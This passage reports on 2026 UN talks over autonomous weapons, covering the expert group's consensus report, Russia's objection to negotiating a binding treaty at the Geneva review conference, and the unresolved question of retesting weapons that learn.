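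The expert group's chair told a United Nations committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down" but says a record number of states favour negotiating binding rules.

The convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, had to make the decision. More than 100 states had been pushing for a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). But all 128 parties had to agree. Løvold reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document, so the conference settled for a mandate to "elaborate"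 an instrument.

That instrument could still require states to retest a weapon after it learns, but any of the 128 parties could block that requirement. For now, each state decides when a weapon has changed enough to need another review.
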